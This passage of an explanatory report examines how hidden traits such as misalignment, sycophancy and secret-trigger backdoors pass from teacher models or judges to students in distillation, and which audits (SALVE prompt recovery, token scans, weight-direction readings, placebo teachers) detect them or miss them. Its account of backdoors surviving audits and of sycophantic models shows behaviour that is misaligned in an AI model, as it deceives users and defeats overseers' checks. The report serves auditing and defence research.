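| Teacher only | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Student only | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

In context distillation, only the teacher receives the prompt. Azarbal and colleagues did much the same with sampled text when they removed the prompt that had encouraged hacking. Inoculation relies on giving the prompt to both teacher and student, so that the prompt accounts for the behaviour and the student has nothing left to learn. Giving the prompt only to the student trains it to resist the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues do this by having a model write responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training it on those responses under prompts that permit misbehaviour. The same prompt can therefore strengthen a habit, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether it affects the target, the input or both.

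Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, make a similar argument for training on preferences. If $p_0$ is the model before training, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from $p_0$, the best achievable model $p^*$ satisfies

$$\ln p^*(y \mid x) = \ln p_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the preferred responses are overconfident, so part of the reward $r$ is for overconfidence. A developer can subtract that part, which changes the target, or add a prompt that asks for overconfidence, which raises $\ln p_0$ for the same responses and leaves the model less of the preference to learn. Bhalla and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B after adding unwanted traits, including overconfidence, to 5% of its training data. Both methods substantially reduced the traits, though the size of the reduction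 varied by trait.

No fixed percentage of a model's behaviour comes from its targets, because their effect depends on the inputs. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code instead of secure code raises misaligned answers from about zero to 20% when the prompts give no reason for the flaws. When the prompts give a legitimate reason, insecure code produces almost none. Askin and colleagues' misaligned teachers passed on less than half as much misalignment when the questions were mathematics problems. Each comparison measures the influence of the particular inputs and targets the researchers varied.

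## What each kind of audit detects and which records it needs

A student learns from an example's input and target together, so an audit that covers only one of them can miss a trait or attribute it to the wrong source. Some recent methods can find hidden traits from the training text alone or the student's weights alone. They work best on simple preferences, and behaviour that appears only under certain conditions is much harder to find.

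### What the prompts show

An input-only audit can find problems in the prompts, such as private records, leaked test questions or an odd string that recurs. In Sumit and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a search of the 3,000 prompts would have found the same rare string 150 times. It would not have shown that the student was learning to refuse after that string, because the refusals were in the responses.

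Prompts also give a rough idea of how much of a trait might pass to the student. Askin and colleagues' students picked up far less misalignment from mathematics problems than from general questions, so an auditor can reasonably treat some prompts as riskier than others. But reading prompts alone can raise false alarms. To reduce misalignment, developers who use inoculation add system prompts that tell a model to be malicious, and an auditor who sees only the prompts could mistake them for a danger.

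### What a reader or a model can find in the text

A text audit also covers the responses, so it can catch insecure code, bad medical advice, flattery and the backdoor's refusals. Text filtering can still miss signals that pass a trait to a student, as it did with Askin and colleagues' filtered answers.

Some of what a human reader misses is still recoverable from the text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. Suppose a teacher wrote responses $y$ to questions $x$ under a system prompt $s^*$ that the auditor does not have. If the auditor puts a candidate prompt $s$ into the original model, its average loss on the responses is

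$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x, s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \parallel p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\right]$$

The first term does not depend on $s$, and the second is zero when $s = s^*$. With enough unfiltered responses sampled at temperature 1, no prompt explains the data better than the true one.

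Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE starts with 128 adjustable vectors in place of a prompt's tokens and tunes them by gradient descent to make the responses as probable as possible. The vectors are not words, so SALVE then instructs the same model to repeat its system prompt, one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 64 possible next sentences, measures the loss with each on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

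Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists written by Qwen2.5-7B teachers that had been told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of the 20 prompts it recovered, 18 named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven other prompt-search methods never named the animal, although most lowered the loss. An older method that also tunes vectors and turns them into words named it 17 times, so SALVE's final search over sentences added little here.

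SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had barely changed the Llama students trained on them. Small changes to those students' training brought out the preferences. The absence of a trait in a student is therefore weak evidence that its training data is clean.

SALVE also works on preference labels. Hu and colleagues used an existing technique to select 25,000 pairs that encourage sycophancy or misalignment from a real preference dataset. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models, and a separate model predicted from each recovered prompt how the student's behaviour would change. For almost every model, at least one recovered prompt pointed clearly to the trait, while prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did. Some recovered prompts also contained invented content, such as disapproval of carbohydrates in a sycophancy prompt.

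All these datasets were built to contain a hidden trait, and most had a single true prompt to recover. An ordinary dataset influences a student in many ways, and one prompt may describe only the strongest influence. SALVE can use almost any training loss, which should include one for matching a teacher's probabilities, but Hu and colleagues did not test it with that loss.

Simpler ways of using a model to inspect the text have done worse. Hadley and Gultepe ran the original model on 512 number lists from a teacher with an added steering vector and on 512 ordinary lists. They compared the model's average activations and found no trace of the teacher's preferred animal, but the gradients of the loss pointed slightly towards the teacher's vector in Gemma, and less clearly in Llama. For teachers given their preference through a prompt, neither activations nor gradients showed anything useful.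 Hadley and Gultepe also knew which vectors to look for, which an auditor would not. SALVE succeeded with prompted teachers, including Llama 3.1 8B, which Hadley and Gultepe also used, so one failed search does not show that a dataset carries no hidden preference.

### What the probabilities and scores add

In a target audit, the auditor can run the teacher and the model it came from on the same text and compare their probabilities. A simple version averages the change in each token's probability over all positions. In Tang and colleagues' bear experiment, the bear tokens were not among the 20 tokens that appeared most often in the teacher's top ten, so a list of the teacher's most common predictions would have looked normal. Only the comparison with the original model revealed the rise in animal-related tokens. To audit a judge, the auditor can have it score the same response with and without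 a suspicious feature, as OpenAI did with goblins.

If a developer finds an unwanted name this way, deleting it from the targets may not stop the student from learning to favour it. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (June 2026), Tamas Madl fine-tuned Pythia-410M teachers to favour particular brands, then removed the favoured brand's token from the student's loss. After neutral prompts, the trained students gave the brand an average probability of 40%, about 2,500 times its probability before training. The averages for individual brands ranged from 9% to 75%.

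This looks inconsistent with the bear experiment, in which deleting names cut transfer sharply. The difference probably comes from how many related tokens each experiment removed. Tang and colleagues deleted ten animals' names in several spellings, whereas Madl deleted one token and left similar ones in the targets. When Madl also removed the 5, 20 or 100 tokens most similar to a number word, the student's probability for that word fell from 49% to 33%, 21% and 3%, respectively. Removing equally common but unrelated tokens had no effect.

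Madl also looked for a score that would predict transfer before any student trains. For the digit experiments, Madl measured how closely the student's first step on noise agrees in direction with the teacher's change in weights. If $\Delta$ is the teacher's change and $d$ is the direction of the student's first update, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d \cdot \Delta}{|d|\,|\Delta|}$$

Calculating coverage requires the teacher's weights before and after its fine-tuning, the student's starting weights, and the planned inputs and targets. Across 54 kinds of noise image, coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's later accuracy on digits. The size of the first update predicted this accuracy poorly, as did how closely the student ended up matching the teacher's extra outputs. In a further test on new kinds of noise, coverage predicted 81.5% accuracy for images that vary sharply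 from pixel to pixel, and the student reached 82.5%. Madl had expected these images to transmit little.

Coverage is not a safe test for language models. Students built from a separately pretrained version of Pythia acquired the masked preference slightly more strongly than students built from the teacher's own base, despite having only a quarter of the coverage. An auditor relying on coverage would have cleared the wrong students. Madl then tested 50 tokens in each of two models. In Pythia-1B, coverage was quite good at distinguishing tokens that transferred from tokens that did not, but in a small Qwen model it was no better than chance. With the threshold set to allow 20% false alarms, it missed 70% of the Qwen tokens that transferred. Several replacement scores based on the geometry of the output layer also failed.

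A target audit should also cover the data that trained the teacher, because testing the teacher's behaviour can be misleading about what it will pass on. When Tang and colleagues wrote the statements about bears in the first person instead of the third, the teacher preferred bears more strongly, but its students picked up less of the preference. Someone who tested only the two teachers would have judged the wrong one to be the greater risk.

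### Tests of the finished student

Questioning the trained student is the most direct test, and it works whether the trait came from inputs, labels, probabilities or scores. It mainly finds traits that someone thought to look for, which is partly why GPT-4o's sycophancy got past OpenAI's checks.

An auditor can search for a preference that shows up in a single word without knowing the word. Madl measured the student's probability for every token after neutral prompts and looked for the token whose probability had risen most abnormally. As a baseline, he trained 30 placebo students whose teachers had no added trait. The scan separated 60 students with a trait from the placebo students almost perfectly, and it worked even when the favoured token's probability was only about 0.02%. The false-alarm rate was 6.7%, slightly above the intended 5%. Leaving a name out of the training targets does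 not hide it from this scan, because the scan measures the rise in the name's probability.

Once the scan finds a token, the developer can edit that token's weights in the output layer to remove what they share with the weights of similar tokens. In Pythia, this edit reduced the masked preference from about 50% to under 0.1%, while a random edit of the same size had no effect. The targeted edit did not make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

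A second approach reads the trait from the change in the student's weights. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B students on number lists from teachers told to love an animal or a colour. For each candidate word $w$, they computed a direction $\hat\tau_w$ from the original model's internal representation of the word. They then measured how strongly the student's update writes in that direction:

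$$s(w) = \sum_m \big|\hat\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m\big|^2$$

Here $\Delta W_m$ is the LoRA change to one of the matrices that add to the model's internal state. The right word ranked first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, "kitten" ranked above "cat" for the five cat students, and "turquoise" ranked above "teal" for one student. Ranking answers to a favourite-animal or favourite-colour question by how much probability they had gained did much worse, even with only 30 options.

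Some word always ranks first, even for a student with no trait, so Amjith and colleagues compared each score with those of ten neutral students. This perfectly separated the 54 students with traits from the neutral ones. An audit can still find the right concept without showing whether the teacher loved or hated it. Students of teachers that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of teachers that loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%).

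Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, do without a list of candidate words. They have one teacher write data for several unrelated tasks and train a separate student on each. A trait that the teacher adds to everything should change every student's weights in much the same way, whereas the skills each task needs should vary. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across tasks, their estimate of the trait's direction is

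$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose four students change by 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 6, 2 and 6 along an independent skill direction. The average change is 1 along the trait direction and 4 along the skill direction, so it is mostly skill. The variances are 0.01 for the trait and 4 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill.

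Egan and colleagues ran experiments on ten tasks, including code, news summaries and lists of minerals. They estimated the weight direction for an animal preference from nine students and removed it from the tenth. In every case they show, some strength of removal eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task. When they pushed the weights far along the same direction, the student began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so an auditor could identify the trait. However, the method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. It also assumes that the trait appears equally in all the datasets, and they did not test conditional traits.

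Both methods of reading weights have so far been tested only on LoRA students trained on sampled text, so we don't know whether they work after full fine-tuning on a teacher's probabilities.

### Behaviour that the searches did not identify

Sycophancy is a harder target than a favourite word, because a sycophantic model agrees with a false claim using the same words that an honest model uses to agree with a true one. Madl trained a Gemma-3-1B teacher to agree with users' factual claims. Students then learned from its probabilities on other claims, with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" removed from the loss. To avoid counting a general habit of saying yes, Madl measured

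$$\Delta\text{agreement with false claims} - \Delta\text{agreement with true claims}$$

The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Also removing similar words from the loss barely changed this (59%), whereas it made a larger difference for the number word.

Coverage hardly varied between sets of training prompts and could not predict the result. The token scan flagged some tokens, but editing them left the sycophancy unchanged. Madl traced the behaviour to the student's inner layers. Combining those layers with the original output layer produced a model as sycophantic as the student. Combining the original inner layers with the student's output layer produced a model that was not sycophantic.

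A direct test for sycophancy would have detected it in these students, since Madl measured the effect that way. The audits, which did not target a specific behaviour, failed to identify it. The experiment used only about 20 test facts, and its training prompts contained the kind of claims that trigger sycophancy, so it does not show that sycophancy passes this easily through unrelated data.

Auditors cannot test directly for a backdoor if they don't know its secret trigger. Madl built a harmless stand-in for a backdoor by training teachers to refuse requests marked "restricted" unless a secret phrase was present. Students learned nearly all of this rule. The scan detected only a side effect in the words for complying, and a search for prompts that would make the student comply without the phrase did not expose the backdoor in either of two model families.

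### Training a second student with a placebo teacher

Tang and colleagues used a placebo teacher as an experimental control, and a developer can use one as an audit. The placebo should differ from the suspect teacher only in the thing being audited. If the developer suspects one batch of fine-tuning documents, they can train the placebo in the same way but replace that batch with neutral documents. Using the teacher's base model instead avoids training a placebo, but the base model also differs from the teacher in every other skill and habit the teacher learned.

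Both teachers supply probabilities for the same saved text. The students start from the same weights and receive the text in the same order. In on-policy distillation the two students would soon write different text, so for a clean comparison the auditor has to give both students fixed text, which departs from the method the developer actually uses. Suppose the auditor trains five pairs and counts flattering answers to 1,000 questions per student (the numbers are invented):

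| Pair | Suspect teacher | Placebo teacher | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% | 9% | 5 |
| 2 | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| 3 | 15% | 8% | 7 |
| 4 | 19% | 13% | 6 |
| 5 | 15% | 13% | 2 |
| Average | 16% | 11% | 5 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.87 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$5 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{1.87}{\sqrt{5}} = 5 \pm 2.3 \text{ points}$$

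If the student gave flattering answers 8% of the time before training, an auditor without a placebo would have attributed a rise of 8 points to the suspect teacher, even though three of those points came from distillation in general. The same design works for judges if both score the same saved responses, but the student then no longer learns from its own latest attempts.

This test requires training ten students instead of one, plus a placebo teacher. The placebo students also serve as the neutral comparisons that the token scan and the weight reading need. Replacing the real student with one that takes less compute is risky. When Tang and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints from only 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps as students, teachers from later in pretraining passed on almost none of their preference, though students from later steps did acquire it.

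If the students clearly differ, the choice of teacher changed their behaviour, but the comparison does not identify which probabilities were responsible. It also cannot detect a trait that both teachers share, such as one inherited from a common base model. It covers only behaviour that the auditor measures, so it would probably miss a secret trigger. A small effect may still exist when the interval includes zero. With the spread in the table, five pairs could easily miss a difference of 1 or 2 points.

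### The records an auditor needs

A developer who has kept only the training text cannot run most of these checks later. The next table lists the other records to keep.

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact starting weights of the student | Transfer depends on them, and labels can be wrong: some Pythia models released as having different initial weights did not |
| Exact version of each teacher or judge | Recomputing the targets; a later version may give different ones |
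| Data that trained the teacher or judge | Two teachers with similar behaviour can pass on different amounts of a trait |
| Hidden prompts, reference solutions and judging criteria | They change the targets but do not appear in the student's text |
| Temperature, truncation and the full loss, including any caps | A cap on each token's contribution can reverse the direction of training |
| Raw scores for every response in a group, before standardization | Standardizing hides whether a judge's preference was large or tiny |
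| Responses that filters removed, and the filter's version | The remaining responses no longer represent the teacher's or student's behaviour |
| The student's own text, with the training step | In on-policy training, the inputs change as the student does |
| Number format of the weights during training | It can change how much of a preference transfers |

An auditor who repeats a training run needs a record of its number format, which is easy to overlook. Repeating the run in the wrong format could lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the teacher was harmless. In Madl's experiments, storing weights in a 16-bit format throughout training reduced the masked preference from 51% to 4% in Pythia and from 79% to 16% in Qwen. The usual mixed-precision training, which keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, left the preference intact. Lower precision hardly affected sycophancy, so it is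 not a general defence.

Keeping every probability is usually impractical, though scores are small enough to keep in full. Full distributions for a trillion tokens would take the 128 petabytes mentioned earlier, whereas a teacher with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A developer who saves the teacher, the text and the settings can recompute any probability an auditor asks for. If the teacher belongs to another company that could later change or withdraw it, the developer has to save the probabilities when the teacher produces them.

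### What developers and disclosure rules reveal

The 2026 reports on Motif 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Beam all describe training on teacher probabilities. Tang and colleagues cite the 2024 report on Gemma 2, Google's open model family, as an example of the common practice of training smaller models on a larger teacher's distributions. These examples do not show how widespread the practice is among the most capable closed models. The most detailed public accounts of judges so far include OpenAI's descriptions of the reward signals behind GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins. OpenAI published these descriptions only after the behaviour had reached users.

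Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which the Commission describes as a common minimal baseline. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists public and private datasets, data scraped from the internet, user data and synthetic data among the sources that providers must describe. The level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets.

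Teacher-written responses clearly count as synthetic data, but a teacher's probabilities for human-written text and a judge's scores do not fit neatly into any of those categories. The categories work better for questions about where content came from, which matter for copyright, than for questions about what a model learned from its targets.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. They may explain what the synthetic data was for but do not have to, so a plain "yes" would be enough, without identifying a teacher model.

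Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reports that the law defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses seed data to create artificial data. Using a teacher to write responses to prompts fits this definition. Probabilities and preference labels might also count as artificial data, but the wording is unclear. The law exempts some systems altogether, including those whose sole purpose is security and integrity, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*.

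An outside auditor could learn from a public summary under either law that a teacher or judge exists. To recompute the targets, the auditor would still need access to that model and its hidden prompts, which the developer would have to grant separately.
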